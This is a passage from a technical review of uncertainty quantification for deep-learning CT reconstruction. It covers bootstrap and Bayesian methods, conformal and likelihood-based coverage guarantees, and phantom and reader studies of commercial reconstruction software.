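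Holden, Pereyra and Zygalakis reported a more encouraging result earlier, in *Bayesian Imaging with Data-Driven Priors Encoded by Neural Networks* (2021). They used a network that builds each image from a short list of hidden values, and ran MCMC on those values instead of the pixels. They describe the resulting probabilities as remarkably accurate, but the images were small handwritten digits, which vary far less than photographs or anatomy.

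### The equivariant bootstrap

The most accurate method that Thong and colleagues knew of in 2024 was the equivariant bootstrap of Julián Tachella and Marcelo Pereyra, which is not Bayesian. A bootstrap treats the reconstructed image as if it were the patient. The software simulates new scans of that image, reconstructs each one, and uses the errors in these reconstructions to estimate the error in the original.

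For an incomplete scan, a plain bootstrap underestimates the error. The reconstruction contains mainly what the scanner and software could recover, so they easily recover it again from a simulated scan. The equivariant version rotates or shifts the image at random, simulates and reconstructs the scan, and then reverses the movement. In a limited-angle scan, a rotation may turn an edge that the scanner recorded well toward the missing directions, and the reconstruction then loses it. That loss indicates how much the original scan lost from edges that already faced those directions.

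Tachella and Pereyra's tests included tomographic reconstruction with LIDC, a collection of lung CT scans. Thong and colleagues report that their results agree closely with those tests, which is some reason to expect the findings from photographs to carry over to CT. They add that the bootstrap did better than all the Bayesian methods even when its network was trained on measurements without any true images.

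The bootstrap does not replace a posterior, however. It gives a confidence set around one reconstruction, and according to Thong and colleagues it can't support the forms of uncertainty quantification that come from Bayesian decision theory. That theory would apply to choosing between a follow-up and waiting. The bootstrap also depends on the first reconstruction. If the software has removed a lesion, none of the simulated scans contains it, so the bootstrap has no example of that lesion being lost.

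### Ambiguity from the null space and from noise

A posterior can have the right total spread for the wrong reasons. *Separating Intrinsic Ambiguity from Estimation Uncertainty in Deep Generative Models*, by Yuxin Guo, Dongrui Deng and Pulkit Grover, therefore splits each image into a part α that the scanner can measure and a part β in the null space. The data depend only on α, so once α is known they say nothing more about β:

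p(x | y) = p(α | y) p(β | α)

As with the network weights earlier, the law of total variance then gives two terms:

Var(β | y) = average over α of Var(β | α) + variance over α of E[β | α]

The first term is the intrinsic ambiguity, which would remain even if the scan had no noise. The second is noise in the measured part that carries over into the null space. Suppose that, for any fixed α, β has a mean of α/2 and a standard deviation of 3, and that the scan leaves α with a standard deviation of 2. The total variance is 9 + 1 = 10. A scan at four times the dose would halve the uncertainty in α, but the total would fall only to 9.25. Adding views would help more because they shrink the null space.

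The split allows a separate rank histogram for the null-space part, β. Guo, Deng and Grover trained one network to estimate α from the data and another to draw β given α. To test the second network, they gave it the true α from simulated cases and ranked the true β among 200 samples. In a Gaussian problem with a known answer, the variances of a diffusion network's samples averaged 98.5 per cent of the correct values, and the histograms were close to flat.

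They then turned to electroencephalography, the reconstruction of brain activity from electrodes on the scalp. With 60 sensors and 4,699 possible sources, most of the answer lies in the null space. The researchers combined the same network for α with two different networks for β, a diffusion model and a variational autoencoder. Over 450 simulated cases, the average reconstructions from the two combinations had almost the same correlation with the truth, 0.698 and 0.693.

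The histograms for the overall size of β showed that the diffusion samples were systematically too large and the autoencoder's were too small. The autoencoder's variance map already looked suspicious because the variance was low everywhere. The diffusion model's map looked plausible, with more uncertainty deep in the brain, where the electrodes are less sensitive, so only the histogram revealed the error. The test requires true images and a known linear forward model, but it doesn't assume that the diffusion model's map is correct.

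### What newer samplers achieve

Guo, Deng and Grover cite *Beyond Accuracy* (Qiu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which diffusion methods with similar accuracy produced very different variances. For the sparse-view CT test, the researchers trained a diffusion model on 23,040 lung slices from LIDC and ran each method 50 times on a simulated scan with 20 views. Without retraining the model, they repeated the test on a slice from a different collection, of patients with lung cancer.

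With one patient slice, coverage is not available, so Qiu and colleagues measured how well the samples agree with the posterior's score, s(x) = ∇ln p(x | y). Samples from the exact posterior satisfy Stein's identity for any smooth function f that doesn't grow too fast:

average of [ s(x)·f(x) + ∇·f(x) ] = 0

The mismatch measure finds the f in a limited class that most violates the identity. Its scale depends on the problem, so it can only rank methods on the same task.

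| Method | PSNR, familiar data (dB) | Mismatch | PSNR, unfamiliar data (dB) | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPS | 31.5 | 2,212 | 24.8 | 2,109 |
| RED-Diff | 31.3 | 84 | 25.4 | 111 |
| DAPS | 28.2 | 11 | 25.0 | 17 |
| PnPDM | 27.4 | 404 | 24.4 | 383 |
| DiffPIR | 22.0 | 2,904 | 20.2 | 3,408 |

DPS and RED-Diff, which searches for an image by optimisation, were almost equally accurate on the familiar data, but their mismatches differed by a factor of 26. DAPS, which adds short MCMC runs between denoising steps, had the lowest mismatch, although it was 3 dB less accurate. Every method was less accurate on the unfamiliar data. Qiu and colleagues write that the mismatch also consistently grew, but in their figures it fell slightly for DPS and PnPDM.

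A low mismatch is weaker evidence of correct spread than it may seem. For a one-dimensional Gaussian posterior with variance σ² and f(x) = x, the left side of the identity is 1 − v/σ², where v is the average squared distance of the samples from the posterior mean. Samples with twice the correct standard deviation give −3, and samples with ten times the correct standard deviation give −99. A sampler that always returned the posterior mean would give 1. The mismatch can therefore be much larger when images miss the data than when they lack variety. Qiu and colleagues name RED-Diff as an example of severe mismatch in a toy problem with a known posterior, yet it came second on CT.

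The measure also assumes that the learned prior is correct. It tests whether a sampler follows the posterior that its own diffusion model implies, not whether the probabilities hold for real patients. Coverage depends on both the sampler's accuracy and the prior's.

Testing a sampler on a small problem with an exact answer isolates the sampler's own errors. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Flow-Based Inverse Solvers Approximate?*, used a two-dimensional prior with eight peaks, for which they could calculate the posterior, and compared the share of samples at each peak with the correct share. A version of DAPS put about 15 per cent of the probability at the wrong peaks, and the recent method MGPS about 9 per cent. DPS-style guidance misplaced between 8 and 28 per cent, depending on its strength. Two sets of exact samples differed by about 1 per cent. If one peak represented an image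 with a lesion, errors like these would distort the lesion's estimated probability.

Xu and colleagues also tested an exact alternative, which draws images from the prior and weights each by its likelihood. It matched the true posterior almost perfectly in two dimensions, but by 128 dimensions one sample carried nearly all the weight, which makes the method unworkable for a CT slice.

A slow calculation can still supply a reference posterior for some larger problems in the physical sciences. *PosteriorBench* (Yao, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) covers four of them: underground flow, source recovery, carbon dioxide storage and light passing through scattering materials. The researchers built the references mainly by drawing many candidates from the prior and keeping those that fit the observations. They then compared eight solvers with these references.

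The lowest relative error that any solver achieved in its standard deviations ranged from 20 to 41 per cent, depending on the problem. In the light-scattering problem, a network with dropout had a slightly smaller error in its mean image than a diffusion sampler called FunDPS (15.5 against 16.1 per cent), but its standard deviations were off by 85 per cent, compared with 29 per cent for FunDPS.

The strength of the pull towards the data explains some of these errors. Yao and colleagues varied this strength at several noise levels in the source-recovery problem. Less noise generally needed a stronger pull, as Bayes' rule predicts, but the strength that gave the best mean differed from the one that gave the best spread. Shi and colleagues tuned their CT settings for mean squared error, so those settings may not give the best spread either.

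None of these three studies measured coverage on CT. At 40 seconds per sample of one slice, a full test that drew 100 samples for each of 2,500 simulated scans would take 116 days on one processor.

### Why spread that tracks error is not calibrated

Many studies report a measure that takes less work, the correlation between the spread of the samples at each pixel and the actual error there. Barba and colleagues found that, for their walnut scans with 20 views, the spread explained 46.2 per cent of the variance in the error, which is the square of the 0.68 correlation reported earlier.

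Correlation does not depend on scale. Suppose the samples have standard deviations of 1, 2 and 3 HU in three regions, and the errors have standard deviations of 10, 20 and 30 HU. The two are perfectly correlated, but an interval of 1.96 sample standard deviations on either side, which should contain the truth 95 per cent of the time, would contain it only 16 per cent of the time.

The walnut data show a milder version of this. Barba and colleagues fitted a line in which the average absolute error is 1.42 times the sample standard deviation, plus a small constant. If the samples were calibrated and the errors Gaussian, the factor would be about 0.8, and with any other error distribution it could be at most about 1. The real errors were therefore about 1.8 times as large as the samples implied, and a nominal 95 per cent interval would contain the truth about 73 per cent of the time. Averaging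 ten samples gained 0.9 dB on the same walnuts, which suggests a similar factor of about 2.

Barba and colleagues also chose a threshold on the spread that flagged 91.3 per cent of the voxels with the largest 5 per cent of errors, along with 9.2 per cent of the remaining voxels. Because the remaining voxels far outnumber the worst ones, about two in three flagged voxels were not among the worst. That proportion is acceptable for a warning map, but flagging voxels in this way does not give the probability that a particular structure is real.

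Xu and colleagues found correlations of 0.76 for photographs with a missing rectangle and 0.53 for photographs with reduced resolution. They avoid the word "calibrated" and say it would require a coverage test or a conformal method, which uses held-out cases to set intervals. The higher correlation comes from an easier task, because nearly all the error lies inside the missing rectangle and any map that highlights the rectangle will correlate with the error.

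Estimating a sampler's average more precisely doesn't improve its calibration. In *Antithetic Noise in Diffusion Models*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran diffusion models in pairs, starting one run from random noise and the other from the same noise with its sign reversed. The errors of the two runs partly cancel, which made confidence intervals for sample averages up to 90 per cent narrower. Those intervals measure only how precisely the runs estimate the sampler's own average, which can still be wrong.

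### What the simulations leave untested

Thong and colleagues used the same forward model to simulate the data and to reconstruct the images. A method can pass such a test and still fail when the scanner is miscalibrated or the patient moves. The test can also be run on real measurements paired with true images, and it then checks the forward model too. For patients, though, the best available "true" image is usually another CT scan, which has its own noise and artefacts.

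The test images also have to represent the patients who will later have scans. If they come from the same hospital as the training images, good coverage on them is weak evidence of good coverage at a hospital with different diseases or scanners. Holden and colleagues propose a statistical test that uses the measured data to detect images for which the learned prior is unsuitable, but they demonstrated it on handwritten digits.

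Coverage is also averaged over images. A method with 100 per cent coverage for half of the patients and 90 per cent for the other half would meet the 95 per cent target. Thong and colleagues acknowledge that errors can cancel like this, but consider it a minor concern while most methods miss the target by so much. It matters more in medicine if the patients with lower coverage are the ones who are ill.

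Like PSNR, whole-image coverage hardly changes when software erases a lesion. In the earlier example, a 512 by 512 image has errors of 10 HU per pixel, here assumed independent, and the software erases every lesion of 100 pixels with a contrast of 20 HU. Erasing the lesion increases the distance between the true image and the posterior mean from 5,120 to 5,124 units, while noise alone makes this distance vary by about 7. Among patients with such a lesion, the coverage of a 95 per cent ball would fall to 86 per cent. If one patient in 100 had such a lesion, overall coverage would fall by less than 0.1 percentage points, too little to detect with 2,500 repetitions.

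Testing the lesion probability itself would avoid this problem, but it requires many more cases. Researchers would have to collect simulated scans for which the software gives a probability near 5 per cent and count how many of those patients really have a lesion. As with posterior samples, getting the standard error down to one percentage point would take about 475 such scans. The result would apply only to lesions of the size, contrast and location simulated.

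## Coverage guarantees from calibration data and from photon statistics

Most of the methods in the last section gave ranges that contained the truth too often or too rarely. Two approaches can guarantee coverage even when the learned prior is wrong. Conformal prediction measures a method's errors on past scans whose true images are known and widens its intervals accordingly. Likelihood-based confidence sets need no past scans and include every image that fits the photon counts well enough.

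### Widening intervals until they cover past scans

Suppose that software estimates the contrast of a liver spot, and a hospital has 19 scans that played no part in training and for which it knows the true contrast. The usual procedure, split conformal prediction, has three steps:

1. For each of the n calibration scans, compute a score that grows with the error, such as the absolute difference between the estimated and true contrast.
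2. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest, where k = (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, and α is the permitted error rate.
3. For a new patient, report every value whose score would be no larger than that.

For 90 per cent coverage with 19 scans, k is 18. If the 18th smallest error is 7 HU and the new estimate is 12 HU, the interval runs from 5 to 19 HU.

The new patient's error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking, so it has an 18/20 probability of being among the 18 smallest. This requires only exchangeability, meaning that the 20 cases would be just as probable in any other order, so the network can be a black box. Wen, Ahmad and Schniter (2025), in *Minimax Multi-Target Conformal Prediction with Applications to Imaging Inverse Problems*, add that if no two scores are equal, coverage cannot exceed the target of 1 − α by more than 1/(n + 1), so a large calibration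 set brings it close to the target. With fewer than 19 scans, a 95 per cent target makes k larger than n, and the interval is infinite.

The 90 per cent coverage is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 19 scans per set, coverage varies around the target from set to set, with a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points. With 512 scans, the standard deviation falls to 1.3 points.

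An interval of fixed width ignores the fact that some scans are clearer than others. If a sampler is available, the interval can start from the range of its samples, say from q₁ to q₂, and the score for a true value z becomes

s = max(q₁ − z, z − q₂)

This is how far the truth falls outside the range, and it is negative when the truth lies inside. A threshold of 3 HU widens a patient's sample range of 8 to 12 HU to an interval of 5 to 15 HU. A negative threshold narrows the intervals of an underconfident sampler. Wen and colleagues stress that the guarantee holds however poor the sampler is, although a poor one gives wider intervals.

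Ekmekci and Cetin apply the procedure to whole images. They place a narrow Gaussian around each sample and keep every image whose density exceeds a threshold, so the set is in effect a collection of equal balls around the samples. Its coverage was close to the target in a test on handwritten digits with 90 per cent of the pixels missing, with 100 images for calibration and 100 for testing. When they set the threshold on training images instead, the sets were larger than necessary.

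They did not run this test on CT, where the balls would be too large to show whether a lesion is present. In the earlier Gaussian example with 512 by 512 pixels, the true image lies about 724 units from any sample. Adding a lesion of 100 pixels with a contrast of 2 units moves an image by only 20 units, so the set contains every sample both with and without the lesion.

### Controlling the error in each organ

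A less demanding goal is to limit the share of pixels whose true value falls outside its own interval. Teneggi, Stayman and Sulam (2025), in *Conformal Risk Control for Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Computed Tomography*, start from a network that predicts a lower and an upper value for each pixel, and widen every interval by a margin λ on both sides. For a tolerance ε, they choose the smallest λ that satisfies

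[n/(n + 1)] × (average share of pixels outside in the calibration scans) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ ε

The expected share for a new patient is then at most ε. The extra term allows for every pixel of the new scan falling outside. With 512 calibration scans and a tolerance of 10 per cent, the average share in those scans can be at most 9.8 per cent.

A single margin for all pixels is wider than necessary where tissue is easier to reconstruct. An earlier method sorts pixel positions into groups with similar errors and gives each group its own margin, but the same position can be liver in one patient and stomach in another. Teneggi and colleagues therefore use segmentation software to outline nine structures in each reconstruction, including the liver, spleen and pancreas, and give each structure its own margin. A stricter version requires the 10 per cent limit to hold within each structure.

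They tested the methods on two collections of clinical scans, TotalSegmentator (1,429 scans) and FLARE23 (1,000 scans). One task was to remove added noise. The other was to reconstruct images from simulated low-dose measurements with 1,000 photons per ray. For each method they repeated the calibration 20 times with 512 scans and tested it on another 128. Pixel values between 0 and 1 represented a window from −175 to 250 HU, which gives these average interval lengths in HU:

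| Method | TotalSegmentator, noise removal | TotalSegmentator, reconstruction | FLARE23, noise removal | FLARE23, reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One margin for all pixels | 49 | 44 | 39 | 26 |
| Four groups of pixel positions | 40 | 40 | 29 | 26 |
| One margin per organ | 37 | 38 | 27 | 26 |
| Error limited in every organ | 50 | 53 | 34 | 33 |

With the first three methods, between 9.5 and 9.8 per cent of all pixels fell outside their intervals. All three therefore met the overall limit, but they covered too much of the background and too little of the organs. If organs fill a fifth of a slice and 30 per cent of their pixels fall outside, an error rate of 5 per cent elsewhere brings the total down to 10 per cent. Only the strict version controlled the error in every organ, and its intervals were 25 to 39 per cent longer than those with one margin per organ.

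The same problem occurs in radiotherapy. *A first application of split conformal prediction for dose prediction* (2026) calibrates separate intervals for different anatomical regions of the predicted dose and checks coverage within each region, since good overall coverage can hide systematic undercoverage in one of them.

The organ guarantee also depends on how the software draws the outlines. Teneggi and colleagues measured an average overlap score of 0.83 to 0.88 between the automatic and reference outlines, where 1 is perfect. The limit applies to the pixels the software labels as liver, which do not exactly match the liver itself.

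### Why the tolerance leaves room for a missed lesion

Teneggi and colleagues calibrated on slices of 256 by 256 pixels. A tolerance of 10 per cent allows 6,553 of the 65,536 pixels in such a slice to fall outside their intervals. A round lesion 10 pixels across covers about 79 pixels, so about 83 such lesions could fit within the tolerance. If software erased one such lesion from every scan and all of its pixels fell outside their intervals, the overall share of pixels outside would rise by only 0.12 percentage points.

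The strict version gives only limited protection, because 1,000 pixels of a 10,000-pixel liver can still fall outside their intervals. Treating lesions as a separate group would not catch erased lesions either, because the segmentation software works from the reconstruction and would label them as normal liver.

*Region-aware error triage for medical image segmentation with groupwise conformal risk control* (2026) cites a study that found a similar limitation when software outlined tumours in combined PET and CT scans. Adjusting one threshold could guarantee an upper bound on the share of missed tumour voxels, but not on the rate of entirely missed lesions, because no threshold can recover a lesion to which the network never responded.

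An interval that contains the true value may still be too wide to be useful. An interval 38 HU wide can include both values from the liver example, 40 HU with a lesion and 60 HU without one, so a radiologist could not use it to determine whether a lesion is present. Teneggi and colleagues deliberately chose difficult settings, and intervals at an ordinary dose should be narrower.

### Bounds on quantities that doctors use

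Conformal prediction can also give an interval for a single clinical quantity, which is often what a doctor wants to know. In *Metric-Guided Conformal Bounds for Probabilistic Image Reconstruction*, Cheung, Netherton and colleagues (2025) compute the quantity in every posterior sample, take the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile, and adjust both ends using past cases.

One of their tests measured fat in chest slices that a diffusion model had reconstructed from 15 simulated projections. They drew 100 samples per slice and used 596 slices for calibration and 199 for testing. The other test involved radiotherapy plans for 40 patients, 30 for calibration and 10 for testing. They repeated each test with 1,000 random splits. The table shows how often the interval contained the true value when the target was 90 per cent.

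| Quantity | Range of the samples | After conformal adjustment | Limits from pixel intervals, also adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fat mass | 80% | 90% | 32% |
| Maximum dose to the heart | 58% | 93% | 65% |
| Heart volume | 44% | 94% | 23% |
| Right lung volume | 18% | 93% | 0% |

The last column comes from measuring the quantity in two artificial images, one made of every pixel's lower limit and the other of every pixel's upper limit. For fat mass, the resulting intervals were three times as long as the adjusted ones and still usually missed the true value. Cheung and colleagues counted a pixel as fat if its value was between −150 and −50 HU. Lowering every pixel's value therefore moves some soft tissue into that range and some fat out of it, so the lower-limit image isn't the one with the least fat.

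The radiotherapy intervals covered more than 90 per cent because the calibration set was so small. With 30 patients and a permitted error of 5 per cent on each side, the rule has to use the largest of the 30 errors on each side. A new patient exceeds each limit about once in 31 cases, which gives a total coverage of about 93.5 per cent. The fat test used 795 slices from 265 patients, so slices from the same patient probably ended up in both the calibration and test sets, making the test easier than one on new patients.

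A hospital could use such an interval to flag a radiotherapy plan when the upper bound for the heart dose exceeds the usual limit of 45 grays. Cheung and colleagues also use the intervals to flag individual samples, including some that look plausible but contain an improbable amount of fat. This check would miss a false nodule in a sample with an ordinary amount of fat.

The quantity can also be the output of diagnostic software. *Task-Driven Uncertainty Quantification in Inverse Problems via Conformal Prediction* (2024) builds an interval for the output the software would have given on the true image. The interval's width shows how much uncertainty the scan and reconstruction add to the diagnosis. The interval does not account for the software's own mistakes, so if the software would miss a tumour even in the true image, an interval that contains its output on that image contains a wrong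 diagnosis.

Calibration must be stricter when several intervals all have to be right at once. If each of five intervals is right 95 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, all five are right only 77 per cent of the time. Wen and colleagues rank each of the five errors against errors of the same kind in a separate set of scans, keep the highest of the five ranks, and apply the conformal rule to it. They tested this on knee MRI scans with an eighth of the usual data, using intervals for five outputs of a diagnostic network. All five intervals were right in 95.1 per cent of cases, against a target of 95 per cent. A method that assumed independent errors reached 97.0 per cent, but its intervals were generally wider.

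They also considered scans that stop as soon as the interval is short enough. Intervals calibrated separately for each stage of the scan then lost their coverage, because the decision to stop depends on the interval itself. Calibrating all the stages jointly restored it.

### When the new case is harder than the calibration cases

Intervals of a fixed width can contain the true value much less often in hard cases than in easy ones. *ACUS* (Deng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) predicted missing X-ray projections from eight simulated views of the chest or jaw. One simple method in the study interpolated between the measured views and used a single error width, set using eight separate cases. For chest scans with scattered views, its nominal 90 per cent intervals contained the true value for 70 per cent of detector pixels when the missing view was within 20 degrees of a measured one. At 40 degrees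 or more, they contained the true value for almost none.

A network that predicted a separate interval width for each pixel covered 81 per cent of the pixels in the near views and 87 per cent in the far ones. Its coverage is not guaranteed, because Deng and colleagues did not calibrate it with a conformal method. They also describe a network trained on jaw images as overconfident on chest images.

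Conformal calibration alone would not have solved this problem, because exchangeability fails if the calibration cases are easier than the new ones. A hospital that buys software calibrated elsewhere has the same problem if its patients or scanners differ. Teneggi and colleagues trained their networks on a different collection of scans from the one they tested on, and the guarantee still held because they calibrated and tested within the same collection. Local calibration is therefore a practical remedy, but it requires a trustworthy reference image for each calibration patient.

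### Keeping every image that explains the photon counts

Gätzner and Kirschner avoid calibration patients altogether. Their set contains every image under which the measured counts are probable enough:

L(x) = −[ln p(y₁ | x) + ln p(y₂ | x) + … + ln p(y_t | x)]

C = { x : L(x) ≤ β + ln(1/δ) }

Here y₁ to y_t are the projections in the order in which the scanner records them, and δ is the permitted error rate. The difficulty is to choose a threshold β that is high enough to keep the true image in the set and low enough to exclude many others. They obtain it by predicting each projection before using it:

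β = −[ln p(y₁ | x̂₀) + ln p(y₂ | x̂₁) + … + ln p(y_t | x̂_{t−1})]

The image x̂₀ is a starting guess, x̂₁ is a reconstruction from the first projection only, x̂₂ from the first two, and so on. Any method, including a neural network, can produce these reconstructions.

To see why the set contains the true image x*, compare how well the reconstructions and the true image predict the data:

R = product over all projections s of p(y_s | x̂_{s−1}) / p(y_s | x*)

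The estimate x̂_{s−1} is fixed before projection s arrives. The counts follow p(y | x*), so the average of the next factor is the sum over all possible counts of p(y | x*) × p(y | x̂_{s−1}) / p(y | x*). The true probabilities cancel, leaving the sum of p(y | x̂_{s−1}), which is 1. The average value of R after the next projection therefore equals its current value, which makes R a martingale.

By Ville's inequality, a gambler who starts with 1 and cannot go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The true image falls outside C only if R exceeds 1/δ, which is 20 for a 95 per cent set. The chance that this ever happens during the scan is at most 5 per cent, so the operator can stop at any time without losing the guarantee.

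Kirschner, Krause and colleagues prove the general theorem in *Confidence Estimation via Sequential Likelihood Mixing* (2025) and trace the idea to work by Herbert Robbins and others around 1970. They point out that the image that best fits all the data can't replace the sequence of predictions. That image was fitted to the same counts it is supposed to predict, so the average of R can exceed 1.

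### How large the sets are

A poor reconstruction makes the set larger, but the set remains valid. If a ray has an expected count of 1,630 and the reconstruction predicts 1,600, that reading raises β above the true image's score by 0.28 on average. A prediction of 1,530 raises it by 3.2. An error of the smaller size in each of 24,320 readings adds about 6,800 in total. By comparison, raising the confidence level from 95 to 99 per cent adds only 1.6.

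Gätzner and Kirschner tested this with 100 images each of lungs, a computer chip and a fibre composite, and simulated every scan with ten different sets of random noise. They used the first ten of each scan's 200 views for the starting guess and the other 190, with 128 detector readings each, to build the set. The total number of photons ranged from ten thousand to a billion.

All the reconstruction methods kept the failure rate below the 5 per cent limit, where a scan failed if the true image left the set at any of the 190 steps. With few photons, the diffusion model came fairly close to the limit, at about 3 per cent for the composite. With many photons, almost no scans failed, because errors in the predictions made the sets larger than necessary.

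For the chip at the highest dose, the average gap between β and the true image's score was 44,000 with the diffusion model, 230,000 with an iterative method that had no learned prior, and 1.6 million with filtered back-projection. Part of the diffusion model's advantage came from averaging the likelihoods of 16 samples at each step, so one sample that predicts the next projection well is enough to keep the threshold low. Averaging the images before computing the likelihood gave larger sets, because blurred edges make sharp changes in the counts hard to predict.

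A gap of 44,000 is small enough to detect some errors. At high doses, the diffusion-based sets usually excluded the true image once it was rotated by one degree, while the sets from filtered back-projection often included it even when it was rotated by more than four degrees.

The set is far too large for detecting a faint lesion. A billion photons over 24,320 readings is about 41,000 per reading. The lesion from the first section changes the expected count by 0.2 per cent. If four rays per view cross it, removing it from the true image raises the score by less than 70, even if the rest of the body absorbed nothing. A liver may be easier to predict than a chip, but the gap would have to shrink by a factor of more than 600 before the set could exclude the image without the lesion.

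The sets can also be converted into maps of pixel intervals. Searching within the set for the most extreme values gave intervals that covered about 99 per cent of pixels but were very wide. Using a diffusion model to generate varied images near the edge of the set gave much narrower intervals that still covered most pixels. The coverage guarantee does not apply to these narrower intervals, because they come from a limited number of realistic samples rather than the whole set.

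The calculation is also slow. It needs a new reconstruction before each projection, so 190 steps with 16 samples require 3,040 diffusion samples for one slice. At the earlier figure of 40 seconds per sample, that would take 34 hours. A second version takes all 200 views at each of 30 increasing exposures, which suits a rotating scanner better and needs fewer steps. Its sets also met the coverage target and again became very conservative at high doses.

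The guarantee from photon statistics depends on the forward model. The simulations used a finer grid than the reconstructions, so the model was slightly wrong, but coverage still held. A real scanner can deviate more from the model. If a detector fault makes an image with a false ring fit the counts better than the true image does, the predictions can come to include the ring, and the set may exclude the true image. Conformal intervals can account for such a fault if the calibration scans also contain it. Neither Teneggi and colleagues nor Cheung and colleagues tested this, because both simulated their measurements from existing images.

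### What the hallucination check can detect

Gätzner and Kirschner used the set to check reconstructions. They drew images from a diffusion model with only loose guidance from the scan data, and flagged every image outside the 95 per cent set. The check flagged more images when the guidance was weaker, and the flagged images had a lower PSNR than the others.

They define a hallucination as an image outside the set, so the result shows that flagged images tend to be less accurate, not that they contain false anatomy. The check is guaranteed to reject the true image in at most 5 per cent of scans. But no reconstruction equals the true image exactly, so a slightly blurred or shifted image may be flagged at a high dose even though it would not mislead anyone. The check also does not show which part of the image is wrong.

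An image that passes the check can still contain a false structure. The check depends only on L(x), which null-space patterns do not change, so a check of this kind could not detect the blood vessels that Iagaru and colleagues added to brain scans. It also misses a false structure that changes the counts too little to cross the threshold, such as the faint lesion above. Gätzner and Kirschner acknowledge that the method controls how often it rejects the true image, but not how often it accepts a wrong one.

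The check is still useful against software that departs from the measurements, for example a diffusion model with too little guidance.

### Three meanings of 95 per cent

The two guarantees and the Bayesian posterior can all carry the label "95 per cent", but they describe different things.

| | Conformal interval | Likelihood-based set | Credible region |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 95 per cent refers to | New patients like those in the calibration set | Repeated scans of the same patient | Possible images of this patient, given this scan |
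| It holds if | The patients are exchangeable | The forward model is right | The forward model and the prior are right |
| A bad learned prior leads to | Wider intervals | A larger set | Wrong probabilities |

If 5 per cent of patients have a liver lesion, software that reports "no lesion" for everyone is right for 95 per cent of patients. This satisfies a 95 per cent conformal guarantee, even though the software is wrong for every patient with a lesion. It would not satisfy the guarantee of a likelihood-based set, which must contain the truth in at least 95 per cent of repeated scans of each patient, including those with lesions.

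Kirschner and colleagues also show how to build such a set from a prior. By Bayes' rule, their condition is equivalent to

p(x | y) ≥ δ p(x)

The set therefore excludes an image only if the scan has reduced its probability by a factor of more than 1/δ, or 20 for a 95 per cent set. If lesions are four times as common as the prior assumes, the posterior probabilities are wrong, but the set still contains the true image at the stated rate.

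In the lesion example, the set drops "lesion" only when the posterior probability of a lesion falls below 0.25 per cent, and "no lesion" only when the probability of no lesion falls below 4.75 per cent. Both answers therefore stay in the set for the two earlier patients, whose lesion probabilities are 34 and 1 per cent, although the first needs a follow-up and the second can wait. The posterior probability distinguishes these patients, but its accuracy depends on the assumption that 5 per cent of such patients have a lesion.

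## What phantom, reader and clinical studies show about reconstruction in use

Scanner makers already sell learned reconstruction, and hospitals use it on patients. *Deep learning reconstruction for detection of liver lesions* (Njølstad, Jensen and colleagues, 2025) names TrueFidelity from GE Healthcare, AiCE from Canon Medical Systems and Precise Image from Philips Healthcare. ClariPi, a South Korean company, sells ClariCT.AI, which removes noise from finished images from other companies' scanners. Researchers who study these products seldom mention a posterior. They mostly test whether images look better and whether radiologists still find lesions at lower doses.

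### One image, at a chosen strength

According to a review by Qurashi (2026), *Low-Dose CT in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, the scanner runs the network as part of its normal reconstruction and sends the result to the hospital's image archive as an ordinary series of slices, with a label that identifies the algorithm. In Qurashi's account, the output includes no posterior samples or uncertainty map.

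Scanner makers train their networks on different high-quality images, so the same scan can look different on two companies' machines. *Impact of a deep-learning image reconstruction algorithm on image quality* describes the GE and Canon networks. One learned from patient images made with a detailed iterative method, and the other from patient and phantom images made with filtered back-projection.

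Users also choose how strongly the network removes noise. TrueFidelity has low, medium and high settings, and *Performance of a Deep Learning Reconstruction Method on Clinical Chest–Abdomen–Pelvis Scans* tested presets called "sharper", "standard" and "smoother". Ahn and Kim (2023), in *AntiHalluciNet*, explain how ClariCT.AI works. Its network predicts the noise n̂ in an image x, and the software subtracts a scaled version of it:

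output = x − s n̂

If the network mistakes a lesion with a contrast of 20 HU for noise, the output keeps 10 HU of that contrast at strength s = 0.5 and none at s = 1. Comparing images at two strengths can therefore show what the network removed. But both images use the same noise estimate n̂, so their difference doesn't give the probability that the lesion is real.

Qurashi suggests setting up the archive to show the learned image beside a conventional one, and returning to conventional reconstruction when the learned image looks inconsistent with the data or with what doctors expect. A structure that appears in only one of the two images is suspect. At a very low dose, though, the conventional image may be too noisy to show whether the structure is real.

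### Lesions in phantoms

A phantom is a test object that researchers scan in place of a patient. They can scan it at any dose as often as they like, and they know exactly what is inside. *Phantom-based performance comparison of two commercial deep learning CT reconstruction algorithms* (Greffier, Roy and colleagues, 2026) compared a normal network with a newer one that produces 1,024 by 1,024 pixel images. It used doses of 12.7, 5.9 and 3 milligrays (mGy), which describe the scanner's output rather than a particular patient's dose.

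They measured noise and sharpness in the phantom and calculated a detectability index, d′, for two simulated abdominal lesions. The index is the difference between an observer's average score with and without the lesion, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. An observer who has to pick which of two images contains the lesion is right with probability

Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative Gaussian distribution. The newer network's d′ was 6 per cent higher at the lowest strength, 46 per cent higher at the middle one and 75 per cent higher at the top one. If d′ starts at 1, a rise of 75 per cent takes the observer from 76 to 89 per cent correct. If it starts at 4, the observer was already right 99.8 per cent of the time.

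Human readers also do better with learned reconstruction in phantoms. *Low-contrast detectability and potential for radiation dose reduction* (Njølstad, Jensen and colleagues, 2022) tested 20 readers with a liver phantom, and the group's later paper cites it as evidence that high-strength reconstruction improves the detection of faint lesions. *Low-contrast lesion detection in neck CT* reports better detection of one-centimetre lesions with learned reconstruction than with iterative reconstruction or filtered back-projection, and concludes that doses as low as 0.5 mGy may be enough if doctors accept uncertainty about smaller features. The lesions always lay in the same anatomical background, which makes the comparison fair but the task easier than in patients, whose anatomy varies.

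The network can produce these gains by supplying prior knowledge or by making the recorded information easier for a reader to use, so they do not show that it recovers information the scan failed to record. Making the information easier to use may help a lot in a phantom with a plain background and less in a real liver, where vessels and patches of fat also look like faint lesions.

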